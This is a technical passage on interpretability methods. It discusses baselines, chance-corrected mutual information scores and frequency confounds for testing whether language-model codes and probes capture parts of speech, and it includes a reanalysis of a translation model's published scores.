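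Control tasks pair random labels with real vectors, while the type-level shuffle pairs random codes with real labels. Both keep each word consistent but break the connection between words of the same class. A large probe can memorise thousands of words, whereas a contingency table can memorise only as much as its one column per code allows. The type-level shuffle therefore measures how much of the score comes from repeated words, and the control task measures how much a probe can learn by itself.

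*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a control task gives *love* only one tag, though it can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. The type-level shuffle has the same limitation for codes that depend on context. If a model gives *love* one code as a noun and another as a verb, a shuffle that gives each word one fixed code cannot reproduce this, and the model's lead over the baseline reflects both how well it groups words and how well it distinguishes their uses. To separate the two, a researcher can replace each token's code with the most common code for its word and compute the score again, since any drop comes from the use of context.

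In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model for the tag reached 74.48 percent accuracy on a control task that assigns each word type a random tag, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. Judged by that gap, it would have been the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Vectors that identify the word contain the information the control task requires, so a high control score partly reflects how easily a probe can extract word identity.

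The same design can test other suspected explanations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Success depends on the state's position in the reasoning, so one control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the within-position control. Researchers could use these controls to test whether a code records only a word's position in its sentence.

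### Untrained networks

Even a network with random weights tends to map similar input vectors to similar output vectors, so nearest-vector lookup may give two similar tokens the same code. Architecture, spelling and word identity can therefore produce some match with linguistic classes before training begins. Higy and colleagues found such a match in their untrained speech models.

Hewitt and Liang found that a recurrent network with random weights can nearly match a trained one when a linear probe predicts part-of-speech tags from its output. They fed the random network ELMo's trained word vectors, which ignore context, and the probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 96.6 percent for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for the second layer. The probe could still recognise individual words easily from the random network's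 output, whereas training had made word identity harder to recover from ELMo's second layer without making part of speech harder to recover.

For discrete codes, comparing a trained model with an untrained one is fair only if both use their codebooks to a similar extent. A random encoder may send nearly all tokens to a handful of random codebook entries. This limits the mutual information between codes and linguistic categories, so the trained model can score higher merely because it uses more entries. Running k-means on the untrained network's vectors, with as many clusters as codebook entries, avoids this problem. Reporting the code entropy H(K) for both models lets readers check that their codebook use is similar.

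Work on sparse autoencoders, with their large dictionaries of entries, has made the need for such baselines plain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained these autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on several altered copies of each model:

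- a copy in which random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, replaced every weight matrix;
- a copy that kept the trained word embeddings and randomised everything else;
- the model's original weights from before training;
- a control in which each token received fresh random noise as its embedding, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

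They scored 100 dictionary entries per autoencoder with an automatic test. A language model described the tokens on which an entry was active, then used that description to judge whether the tokens marked in new text were ones that activated the entry. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised copies overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. Training made more difference in smaller models.

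The noise control suggests that random networks did so well because randomising the weights leaves word identity intact. A word still enters the network with the same vector each time, whereas noise destroys its identity. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each dictionary entry responded to. In the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in the randomised models most entries remained tied to one or a few tokens. An entry that is active only on *the* is easy to describe, just as a code that contains only *the* is perfectly homogeneous. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders find something in trained models, but not that they find nothing.

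Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model trained. Some of their dictionaries had random entries, and in others each entry had to stay close to its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

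The closest matches mostly came from dictionaries whose entries could move slightly, which may be enough to learn something. Completely random entries did as well as trained ones at predicting concepts in some settings, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both, but scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of entries, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. They present their results as a critique of the evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. A similar baseline for codebook models would keep the trained encoder and replace the codebook with random vectors. If the score hardly changed, the agreement would come mainly from the encoder rather than the learned codebook.

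### K-means on the input embeddings

The input embeddings of a trained text model contain a good deal of grammatical information. Clustering them with k-means, using as many clusters as the model has codes, shows how well the embeddings alone match linguistic categories. If the codes of a model that processes whole sentences score no higher than these clusters, those codes may still match parts of speech, but researchers cannot attribute the match to the model's use of context.

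A model like that of Bao and colleagues looks up codes directly from word embeddings. K-means clusters the same kind of vectors, so for such a model the baseline tests only whether training the codebook together with the model produced better groups than clustering afterwards. Researchers should also state whether k-means counted each word once or once per occurrence. Counting occurrences pulls the cluster centres towards common words and can change both the clusters and H(K).

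### Correcting the score for chance

Instead of reporting a random score separately, researchers can subtract it. The usual correction considers every table with the same row and column totals as the real one, as if someone had shuffled the codes over the tokens. The expected mutual information is the average over these shuffles:

E[I] = Σ over cells Σ over n of P(n) × (n/N) log₂(nN / ab)

Here a and b are the cell's row and column totals, and P(n) is the probability that a random shuffle puts n tokens in the cell. P(n) follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, stress that the correction matters most when the dataset is small compared with the number of clusters. The adjusted mutual information is

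AMI = (I − E[I]) / (M − E[I])

where M is an upper limit on I, such as the average of H(C) and H(K). AMI is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random codes.

Suppose there are four tokens, two nouns and two verbs, and two codes with two tokens each. There are six ways to assign the codes. Two of them separate nouns from verbs perfectly, for 1 bit of mutual information, and the other four put one noun and one verb in each code, for 0 bits. The expected mutual information, E[I], is therefore 1/3 of a bit. Perfect codes have an AMI of (1 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1, and mixed codes have (0 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = −0.5. If every token has its own code instead, every shuffle has the same mutual information as the original, so AMI is 0.

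AMI does not correct for repeated words, because its random tables are made by shuffling tokens. In the six-word example, E[I] is about 0.07 bits, and the arbitrary codes still get an AMI of 0.73. Counting each word once changes the result completely.

| Six words with arbitrary codes | V | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Counting each word once | 0.65 | −0.15 |

When each word counts once, shuffling items is the same as shuffling word types, so AMI uses the right baseline and scores these codes below chance, as it should. For scores that count tokens, researchers still need to shuffle the word types themselves. They can then replace E[I] in the formula with the average mutual information across those shuffles.

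AMI can also mislead researchers who compare many codebooks and keep the one with the highest score. Romano, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Standardized Mutual Information for Clustering Comparisons*, generated six random clusterings of 500 items, with 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 clusters, and compared each with a reference of 10 equal classes. With an unbiased measure, each would score highest in about 17 percent of trials. The clustering with 22 clusters had the highest ordinary mutual information in more than 90 percent of 5,000 trials and the highest AMI in 24 percent. The one with 2 clusters had the highest AMI in only 8 percent. The AMI of random clusterings averages zero for any number of clusters but varies more when there are many, so the highest of several scores is more likely to come from a large codebook. AMI also varies more when there are fewer items, so random clusterings of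 20 items scored highest more often than random clusterings of 100.

Their remedy, standardised mutual information, divides the excess over chance by its standard deviation:

SMI = (I − E[I]) / √Var(I)

Romano and colleagues recommend standardized mutual information when a study compares more than three clusterings and the table averages fewer than five items per cell. With 17 tags, the table falls below that average at fewer than 5,440 tokens for 64 codes, or fewer than 87,040 for 1,024 codes. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tokens, so for anything larger than a small test set, it is easier to estimate the mean and standard deviation from repeated shuffles.

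Besides the bias from including the codes' entropy in the denominator, described earlier, Jerdee and colleagues identify a bias in normalised mutual information towards too many groups. It arises because the measure leaves out the bits needed to describe the contingency table. Suppose a receiver knows every token's code and we want to send every token's tag in as few bits as possible. Mutual information is the number of bits saved per token if the receiver already has the table. When every token has its own code, the table lists each token's tag, so sending it takes as many bits as sending the tags. Knowing the codes then saves nothing, even though ordinary mutual information is at its maximum.

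Jerdee and colleagues therefore subtract the information needed to describe the table, which gives the reduced mutual information, and normalise the result by the true classes alone. They prefer this to AMI because most random tables with fixed totals are nearly uniform, whereas tables for real clusterings are usually uneven, so AMI's correction is based on tables unlike the real one. In their tests on artificial networks, the usual NMI mostly favoured a method that found far too many groups, while their own measure favoured a more conservative version of that method. Adjusted and reduced mutual information gave fairly similar results, so making some correction matters more than choosing between these two. Both treat every token as a separate item, and neither replaces the type-level shuffle.

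### Significance and size

A permutation test shuffles the labels many times, and the p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the labels match the codes at least as well as the real labels do. A very small p-value rules out chance as defined by that shuffle, but the match may still be weak.

With enough tokens, even a negligible match is statistically significant. Suppose 64 codes give 0.01 bits of information about 17 tags with an entropy of 3.5 bits. The codes then remove only about 0.3% of the uncertainty about the tag (a homogeneity of 0.003). On a million tokens, a token shuffle would give an average of 0.0007 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.00003, so the codes would score nearly 300 standard deviations above the shuffled average. The arbitrary codes for the six words would also pass this test easily, because the test counts 40 occurrences of *the* as 40 independent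 pieces of evidence.

In *Unsupervised Classification of English Words Based on Phonological Information*, Morita and O'Donnell (2026) report a highly significant but modest match between word clusters and word origins. They clustered 38,731 English words using only each word's sequence of sounds. This produced two large clusters and a small one of 203 words ending in *-ity*. They then compared the clusters with the origins of 3,535 Germanic and 10,637 Latinate words. Agreement (V) was 0.198, and none of 100,000 random permutations of the origins scored as high (p < 0.00001).

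The test counted each word once, so repeated words could not inflate the result, and the evidence against chance is very strong. But with about 14,000 words, random permutations would typically give a V well below 0.001, so even a score of 0.01 would have been significant. The V of 0.198 is a loose match, largely because the model divided words of French origin almost evenly between the two main clusters.

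English allows "brought the professor the new device" but not, by the usual account, "delivered the professor the new device", and linguists have linked this difference to the Germanic or Latinate origin of the verb. Despite their modest V, Morita and O'Donnell's clusters predicted which verbs allow the construction with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent for the verbs' true origins. *Pass*, for example, is Latinate but allows the construction, and the model put it in the Germanic-like cluster because of its sounds. A modest V can therefore mean that the clusters follow a real distinction that the reference classes capture imperfectly, though showing this took a separate test with different data.

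### Variation between training runs

A baseline or permutation test on one trained model doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the model were retrained. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds can produce different codes. If V varies by 0.05 between runs of the same design, a difference of 0.03 between two designs could come from the seeds alone. Researchers should train each design several times with different seeds and report the range of V, along with the range for untrained networks with different seeds.

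The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders repeatedly on the same language model and data, changing only the seed. For an autoencoder with 131,000 dictionary entries trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the entries were shared across seeds. They saw the same pattern in three language models and with several types of autoencoder, although an older type was more stable than the newer TopK type. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down a model's vectors, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

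These figures may not carry over to codebooks, which are much smaller, but two runs can still get the same score with different codes. Suppose two models each use 64 codes equally often and perfectly separate tags with 3.5 bits of entropy, so homogeneity is 1 for both. If they subdivide each tag independently, one by topic and the other by spelling, their codes share only 3.5 of 6 bits, and the V between the two sets of codes is 0.58. Scoring runs against each other as well as against the tags reveals this difference. If runs agree with each other much more closely than with the tags, training reliably produces some other grouping, and comparing the codes with more part-of-speech tagsets may not identify it.

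## Separating part of speech from word frequency

Codes that sorted words only by frequency would still match parts of speech to some degree. Determiners, pronouns and auxiliary verbs are few and very common, while the rest of the vocabulary is mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) found that more than half of the rare words in each of two vocabularies were nouns. Codes could therefore score well against part-of-speech tags by capturing grammar, frequency or both.

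One check is to score the same codes against word-frequency bands. Bao and colleagues did this for their translation model and concluded that its codes relate more closely to part of speech than to word frequency. Their published figures also support a different reading, because which score is higher depends on which entropy is used in the denominator.

### A translation model with 64 codes

Most translation models generate a sentence one subword at a time, and each prediction depends on the subwords before it. A non-autoregressive model generates all the subwords at once. This can be more than ten times as fast, but the model predicts each subword without using the others as input, so they may not fit together. CNAT, the model by Bao and colleagues, first predicts one code for each position in the translation, then generates all the subwords at once, using the codes as a rough plan.

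Some earlier models of this kind used more than 32,000 codes, each standing for a chunk of several words. Another used syntactic labels, which require a parser. Bao and colleagues wanted a small set of codes that could serve the same purpose as syntactic labels without a parser, and they chose 64.

During training, CNAT derives the codes from the embeddings of the subwords in the correct translation. The output layer uses the same embeddings to score every candidate subword. CNAT uses a conditional random field to predict the codes from the source sentence. The field scores each code at its position and each pair of neighbouring codes, then finds the sequence with the highest total score.

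The codes improved translation considerably. Bao and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a human reference from 0 to 100. On the IWSLT14 German-to-English test set, CNAT scored 31.15, compared with 23.78 for their baseline without codes and 34.29 for an ordinary model that writes one subword at a time. On the development set, 64 codes worked better than 32 or 128.

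When the decoder received codes taken from the reference translation instead of predicted ones, BLEU rose from 31.15 to 59.12. Bao and colleagues saw this as evidence that the codes are useful. The increase shows that the codes carry a lot of information about the words, but not what kind. Each reference code narrows the decoder's choices by identifying which of 64 groups the correct subword belongs to. Groups based on frequency, or even arbitrary groups, would also narrow the choices.

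### The published scores

Bao and colleagues then compared the codes with two sets of classes on the IWSLT14 test set. The first was part-of-speech tags, with each word's tag copied to its subwords. The second was bands of subword frequency, with as many bands as tags. They do not specify in the paper where the bands begin and end.

| Classes | Homogeneity | Completeness | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
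| Frequency | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

They concluded from the higher V that the codes are more related to part of speech than to frequency, and added that homogeneity supports the same conclusion. They did not discuss completeness, which is slightly higher for frequency.

### The same scores as shared information

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it needs only the published scores. Completeness is I(C;K)/H(K). Both rows describe the same codes, so H(K) is the same in both, provided that both rows count the same tokens. Multiplying completeness by H(K) then gives the information that the codes share with each set of classes:

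I(codes; part of speech) = 0.47 H(K)

I(codes; frequency) = 0.48 H(K)

The codes therefore share at least as much information with frequency as with part of speech. The scores are given to only two decimals, so the true difference could be anything from zero to 0.02 H(K). With 64 codes, H(K) is at most 6 bits, so the difference is at most 0.12 bits. The two amounts are nearly equal, and the scores don't support the claim that the codes carry more information about part of speech than about frequency.

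Dividing the shared information by homogeneity gives the entropy of each set of classes:

H(part of speech) = 0.47 H(K) / 0.70 = 0.67 H(K)

H(frequency) = 0.48 H(K) / 0.62 = 0.77 H(K)

Part of speech has the higher V because of this difference in entropy. V divides twice the shared information by the sum of the two entropies, which gives 0.94/1.67 = 0.56 for part of speech and 0.96/1.77 = 0.54 for frequency. Frequency's numerator is slightly larger, but its denominator is proportionally larger still. Rounding cannot explain the entropy gap, because the unrounded values would be at most 0.68 H(K) for the tags and at least 0.76 H(K) for the bands.

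This argument would fail if the homogeneity and completeness columns were swapped, which is an easy mistake to make. In that case, the tags would have about 1.5 times the entropy of the codes. Since 17 tags have at most 4.09 bits of entropy, the codes would have at most about 2.7 bits, equivalent to six or seven codes used equally often. The paper's appendix lists 62 codes in use, so a swap is unlikely.

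The entropy of the frequency bands depends on where the researcher divides them. If the tags have about 3.5 bits of entropy, a realistic figure for English, the bands have about 4.0 bits, which is near the maximum for 17 classes and suggests that the bands contain roughly equal numbers of tokens. If the bands instead had the same entropy as the tags and still shared 0.48 H(K) with the codes, V would be 0.57 for frequency, slightly ahead of part of speech. This shows how much a small change in the bands could matter, but it is not a prediction, because coarser bands would probably share less information with the codes too.

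*On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020) reports mutual information under six normalisers, so readers can see whether a result depends on the choice of normaliser. The table below does something similar for CNAT, with figures calculated from the published scores.

| Mutual information divided by | Part of speech | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the codes (completeness) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
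| Entropy of the classes (homogeneity) | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic mean of the two (V) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Joint entropy of codes and classes | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Part of speech scores higher than word frequency whenever the entropy of the classes is in the denominator. Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026) warn in *NMINE* that symmetric normalisation can have this effect, favouring the variable with lower entropy even when it shares less information.

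Jerdee and colleagues recommend dividing mutual information by the entropy of the true classes, which here would give homogeneity. They recommend this because the true classes stay fixed while different clusterings are compared. The CNAT comparison instead keeps the codes fixed and varies the classes, so the same reasoning supports dividing by the entropy of the codes.

The homogeneity scores remain valid as a description. The codes remove 70 percent of the uncertainty about the tag and 62 percent of the uncertainty about the band. The contrast may be even greater than it looks, because the two scores have different maximums. Every subword in CNAT has one fixed code and one fixed frequency band, so the codes could in principle determine the band completely. For part of speech, fixed codes could reach a homogeneity of only about 0.89, based on the English figures given earlier (3.22 of 3.61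 bits). The codes therefore come closer to determining a subword's tag than its band, although they carry about as much information about each.

### What the individual codes contain

In their main text, Bao and colleagues show the tag distributions of only the ten most frequent codes. They call these distributions sharp and the codes meaningful. In four of the codes, nearly all tokens have the same tag: punctuation in two, pronoun in one and determiner in one. In the other six, the most common tag covers 41 to 89 percent of tokens.

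An appendix gives the three most common tags for each of 62 codes. In 25 codes, one tag covers at least 90 percent of tokens, and in seven, no tag covers half. Of these 25, 21 contain punctuation or closed-class words, such as pronouns, prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and the other four contain mainly nouns, verbs or adverbs. The purest codes therefore mostly cover the part of the vocabulary where frequency and part of speech are hardest to tell apart.

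Some codes may stand for a single very common word. One code is 61 percent pronouns, 30 percent subordinating conjunctions and 9 percent determiners, which fits the word *that*. Another is 71 percent particles and 28 percent prepositions, which fits *to*. These matches are guesses, because the appendix doesn't list the words, but the training method makes them plausible. The moving average that updates the codebook counts every occurrence of a subword, so a very common subword strongly shifts the nearest codebook vector and can end up sharing its code with few other subwords.

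Such a code raises both scores without showing that the model has grouped words by either property. A type-level shuffle would measure this effect, but Bao and colleagues report no baseline for either score.

### Frequency in word embeddings

CNAT assigns codes by looking up embeddings, so any information about word frequency in the embeddings can affect the codes. Several studies have found such information in embeddings.

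The closest evidence comes from other translation models. Gong and colleagues examined the embeddings of an English-to-German model, calling the most common 20 percent of the vocabulary "popular" and the rest "rare". More than 90 percent of the nearest neighbours of rare words were also rare, compared with the 80 percent expected if neighbours were chosen at random. Their stronger evidence is that popular and rare words lay in different regions when they projected all the embeddings onto the two main directions of variation. *Frequency-Aware Contrastive Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports the same separation in the output embeddings of a translation model. This finding is relevant to CNAT because its codes come from embeddings that it shares with its output layer.

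The pattern also appears outside translation. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Mu and Viswanath that the few strongest directions shared by all word vectors encode frequency instead of meaning. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) trained three standard kinds of embedding, including GloVe, on English Wikipedia and measured the average similarity of random word pairs. In all three, pairs of very common words were the most similar. In GloVe, words of similar frequency were fairly similar to each other at every frequency level, while words of very different frequency were not.

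Gong and colleagues attribute the separation between the embeddings of popular and rare words to how often training updates them. Embeddings usually start near the origin, and training moves a word's embedding mainly when the word occurs. In their study, the embeddings of popular words moved on average twice as far as those of rare words, which stayed near their starting point.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, found what looks like the opposite. They tracked embeddings across saved stages of training and measured how far each token strayed from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 language models, the correlation between this distance and log frequency was about −0.5, so common tokens moved less. But they left out the early part of training, so the two findings are compatible if common words move far at first and then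 settle, while rare words keep drifting. The pattern was weaker or absent in two EuroBERT models, where the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

Models that read whole sentences also show effects of frequency. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball that contained all ten of the word's vectors in BERT, a language model. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. The vectors of common words are therefore more spread out, which could give those words a greater variety of codes. Common words also tend to have more meanings, so frequency may not be the only cause.

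None of these studies examined CNAT, but the training method in *FRAGE* suggests a direct experiment. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to tell rare words from popular ones by their embeddings, and trained the embeddings to make that network fail. The embeddings of rare and popular words then mixed together, and translation on IWSLT14, the dataset used for CNAT, improved from 33.12 to 33.97 BLEU. A researcher could learn a codebook from such embeddings. If the codes still matched part of speech as well as before, word frequency would probably not explain the match. However, the method removes only the frequency differences that the second network can detect, so finer ones might remain.

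### Conditional mutual information

Separate scores for part of speech and frequency cannot show how far the two overlap. A better measure is the information that codes give about the tag of a token whose frequency band we already know. With P for part of speech and F for frequency band, this conditional mutual information is

I(K;P|F) = H(P|F) − H(P|K,F)

The first term is the uncertainty about the tag once we know the frequency band, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the code. If the codes match part of speech only because both follow frequency, the difference is zero. The reverse measure, I(K;F|P), is the information that the codes give about frequency when we already know the tag.

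Suppose a text has 100 tokens, half of them function words and half nouns. Most of the function words are common and most of the nouns are rare. Model A assigns codes purely by frequency. Model B assigns 80 percent of function words and 20 percent of nouns to code 1, regardless of their frequency.

| | Tokens | A: code 1 | A: code 2 | B: code 1 | B: code 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common function words | 40 | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
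| Common nouns | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Rare function words | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Rare nouns | 40 | 0 | 40 | 8 | 32 |

If we ignore frequency, the two models have the same contingency table. In both, code 1 covers 40 function words and 10 nouns, and code 2 covers 10 function words and 40 nouns. Every measure that uses only this table, including V, gives them the same score. The mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

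The models differ within each frequency band. Knowing that a token is common leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its tag. In model A, every common token has code 1, so the code gives no further information about the tag. In model B, the common tokens with code 1 are 32 function words and 2 nouns, which have a tag entropy of 0.32 bits. Those with code 2 are 8 function words and 8 nouns, which have an entropy of 1 bit. The weighted average is 0.54 bits, so model B's code removes 0.72 − 0.54 = 0.18 bits of uncertainty. The result is the same for rare tokens.

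| Information from the codes, in bits | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| About part of speech | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| About part of speech, given frequency | 0 | 0.18 |
| About frequency | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| About frequency, given part of speech | 0.72 | 0 |

The four quantities are linked. The codes' total information about tag and band together is the same whichever we learn first, so

I(K;P) + I(K;F|P) = I(K;F) + I(K;P|F)

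For model B, this is 0.28 + 0 = 0.10 + 0.18. Rearranged, the equation shows that the two conditional quantities differ by exactly as much as the two ordinary ones:

I(K;P|F) − I(K;F|P) = I(K;P) − I(K;F)

For CNAT, the right-hand side is about −0.01 H(K), so its codes add no more information about the tag when the band is known than about the band when the tag is known. Neither quantity can be determined from the published scores. I(K;P|F) could be anywhere from nearly zero, as in model A, to about half of H(K). Measuring it would require only one more count of the same data, with tokens grouped by code, tag and band together.

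Linguists already use conditional mutual information to handle overlapping categories. In *Predicting Declension Class from Form and Meaning*, Williams, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) asked how much a noun's spelling and meaning reveal about its declension class, the pattern of endings it takes. Grammatical gender is related to all three, so they measured the information that remained once gender was known. In both Czech and German, spelling and meaning still helped predict declension class.

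Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem in *Meaning to Form*, which measures the link between a word's sound and its meaning. Their meaning vectors also encoded part of speech, and in some languages all verbs share an ending, which would create a trivial link. They conditioned on part of speech and still found a small but significant link in Dutch, English and German.

Conditioning on frequency can also remove too much. Determiners are common because of their grammatical role, so some of the information the codes carry about part of speech is also information about frequency. In model B, the codes depend only on part of speech, yet conditioning on frequency lowers the information from 0.28 to 0.18 bits. The other 0.10 bits are shared between part of speech and frequency, and no calculation from the table can attribute them to just one. I(K;P|F) is therefore a conservative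 estimate of how much the codes reveal about part of speech.

### Scoring within frequency bands

I(K;P|F) averages the scores of the frequency bands, weighted by the number of tokens in each. Reporting each band's score separately shows which bands contribute most to the match. A model might separate common pronouns from common prepositions but treat all rare words alike. Or it might separate nouns from verbs of middling frequency, which would be better evidence that its codes match grammatical classes.

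If a frequency band is too wide, it contains words of quite different frequencies, and codes that follow frequency can still appear to follow part of speech within it. If it is too narrow, it may contain only one or two very common words, so the band nearly determines the tag and the codes can add little information. Repeating the calculation with twice as many bands shows whether the result depends on their width.

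Splitting the data also increases chance agreement. With 17 tags, 64 codes and 100,000 tokens, the chi-squared approximation gives an average of 0.007 bits for codes shuffled over all tokens. With 17 bands, the average is up to 17 times as large, about 0.12 bits, because each band has its own table.

A type-level shuffle within each frequency band gives a fairer baseline, because common subwords exchange codes only with other common subwords. The shuffle roughly preserves the relation between code and frequency but breaks any further relation with part of speech. If CNAT's real codes scored much higher than the shuffled ones, they would group words by something closer to grammar than frequency. The test has little power in the top bands, which contain few subwords to shuffle.

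### Words with two tags

A word such as *drink* can be a noun or a verb. Both uses have the same spelling and, if the researcher counts word forms, the same frequency. If a model gives *drink* one code as a noun and another as a verb, neither frequency nor word identity can explain the difference.

I(K;P|W) measures the information that the code K gives about the tag P when we already know the word W. CNAT's fixed codes cannot provide any such information, but codes that depend on context can. Suppose *drink* occurs ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb, and the model assigns code 3 to nine of the nouns and two of the verbs, and code 8 to the rest. Without the code, the uncertainty about the tag is 1 bit. Knowing the code reduces it to 0.60 bits, so the code provides 0.40 bits of information.

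A single word is weak evidence, since the two codes might reflect its topic or position in the sentence rather than its part of speech. The result is more convincing if code 3 also covers the noun uses of *walk* and *call*, and code 8 covers their verb uses. A researcher can test this by labelling each code with its most common part-of-speech tag among all words except *drink*, then using those labels to predict the tag of each occurrence of *drink*.

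Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed a related method for continuous vectors in *Conditional probing*. They trained one probe on a word's context-free embedding and another on that embedding together with the vector under study. The difference in performance measures what the vector adds. Comparing a probe on the vector alone with a probe on the embedding can mislead. A vector that recorded only the tags of ambiguous words would score worse than the embedding, even though it contained exactly the information the embedding lacks.

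On English text with 17 universal tags, the two layers of ELMo added 0.22 and 0.20 bits to the embedding. The simpler comparison gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits, which made the second layer look worse than it was. Such gains are small because most words nearly always have the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* likewise found that BERT contained at most 12 percent more information about the linguistic property it studied than a control. Discrete codes keep only part of what a vector contains, so researchers should expect I(K;P|W) to be a fraction of a bit and report it as a share of H(P|W), its upper bound.

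### Words held out from training

Researchers can set a word's frequency directly by inventing the word. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a test that gives BERT a new word in a phrase such as "the blick", which suggests a noun, or "they dax", which suggests a verb. The test then checks whether BERT scores "I went to a blick" higher than "I went to a dax". BERT generalised in this way to some extent.

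*Abstraction via exemplars?* (2023) describes the original experiment by Kim and Smolensky, in which each new word began with a random embedding and training on a single example changed only the new words' embeddings. In the 2023 follow-up, the researchers plotted known nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in two dimensions and found that each category occupied a region. They then picked random points from these regions and converted them back into embeddings for new words. With these embeddings, BERT scored 81 percent on the test of nouns against verbs, so lying in the right region was often enough for the model to treat a word as a noun or a verb.

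The experiment can also be run on codebook models, since a code also stands for a region. A researcher could add 50 invented nouns and 50 invented verbs, show the model each one in the same number of sentences, train only their embeddings, and look up their codes. All 100 words would have the same frequency, so frequency could not explain a difference between the noun codes and the verb codes. For CNAT, each invented word would need its own vocabulary entry, because the model would otherwise build it from familiar subwords that already have codes.

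With very few example sentences per word, the embeddings might hardly move from their starting points, and all 100 words could get the codes of other rare words. Repeating the test with 1, 10 and 100 sentences per word would show whether nouns and verbs separate as the model sees more examples. If all the words instead moved together from the codes of rare words to those of common ones, the codes would reflect frequency.

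## Results from text models

Few published tests on text models control for word frequency. Most report a score and one or two baselines, and they differ in the text, tags and measure they use. The clearest comparisons come from older work on models built specifically to discover parts of speech.

### Models built to find parts of speech

Part-of-speech induction sorts the words of unlabelled text into classes. Three neural systems for this task were tested in the same way, by sorting the words in all the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank into 45 clusters and scoring these against the 45 part-of-speech tags.

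Tran and colleagues added two networks to their neural hidden Markov model. One builds each word's vector from its letters, and the other summarises the preceding words of the sentence to help predict the next state.

*Unsupervised Learning of Syntactic Structure with Invertible Neural Projections* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) began with word vectors trained on a billion words. The starting model was a Gaussian hidden Markov model, in which each state produces vectors scattered around a mean. The classes overlap in the original vector space, so He and colleagues trained a network to reshape the space until the states fitted it better. The network must be invertible, or it could fit the data perfectly by moving every word to the same point.

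The third system, described in *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022), is an autoencoder. The encoder uses contextual vectors from the language model ELMo to assign a sequence of classes to a sentence. The decoder rebuilds each word from its class, using hand-written features such as suffixes, hyphens and capital letters.

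| System | Source | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden Markov model | Tran and colleagues | 62.5% | 41.4% | 0.533 |
| Brown clusters | Tran and colleagues | 68.2% | 49.9% | 0.630 |
| Neural hidden Markov model | Tran and colleagues | 59.8% | 45.7% | 0.542 |
| The same, with spelling | Tran and colleagues | 74.1% | 48.3% | 0.661 |
| The same, with preceding words | Tran and colleagues | 65.1% | 52.4% | 0.604 |
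| The same, with both | Tran and colleagues | 79.1% | 60.7% | 0.717 |
| Gaussian hidden Markov model | He and colleagues | 75.4% | – | 0.685 |
| The same, with invertible network | He and colleagues | 80.8% | – | 0.741 |
| Autoencoder | Zhou and colleagues | 83.2% | 65.8% | 0.776 |

On the same corpus, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues measured a V of 0.0002 for random clusters and 0.96 for a supervised tagger. Brown clusters are a more useful baseline than random ones. They give each word type one fixed code, as a type-level shuffle does, but that code depends on the word's neighbours. The autoencoder's lead of almost 0.15 over Brown clusters therefore can't come from repeated words alone.

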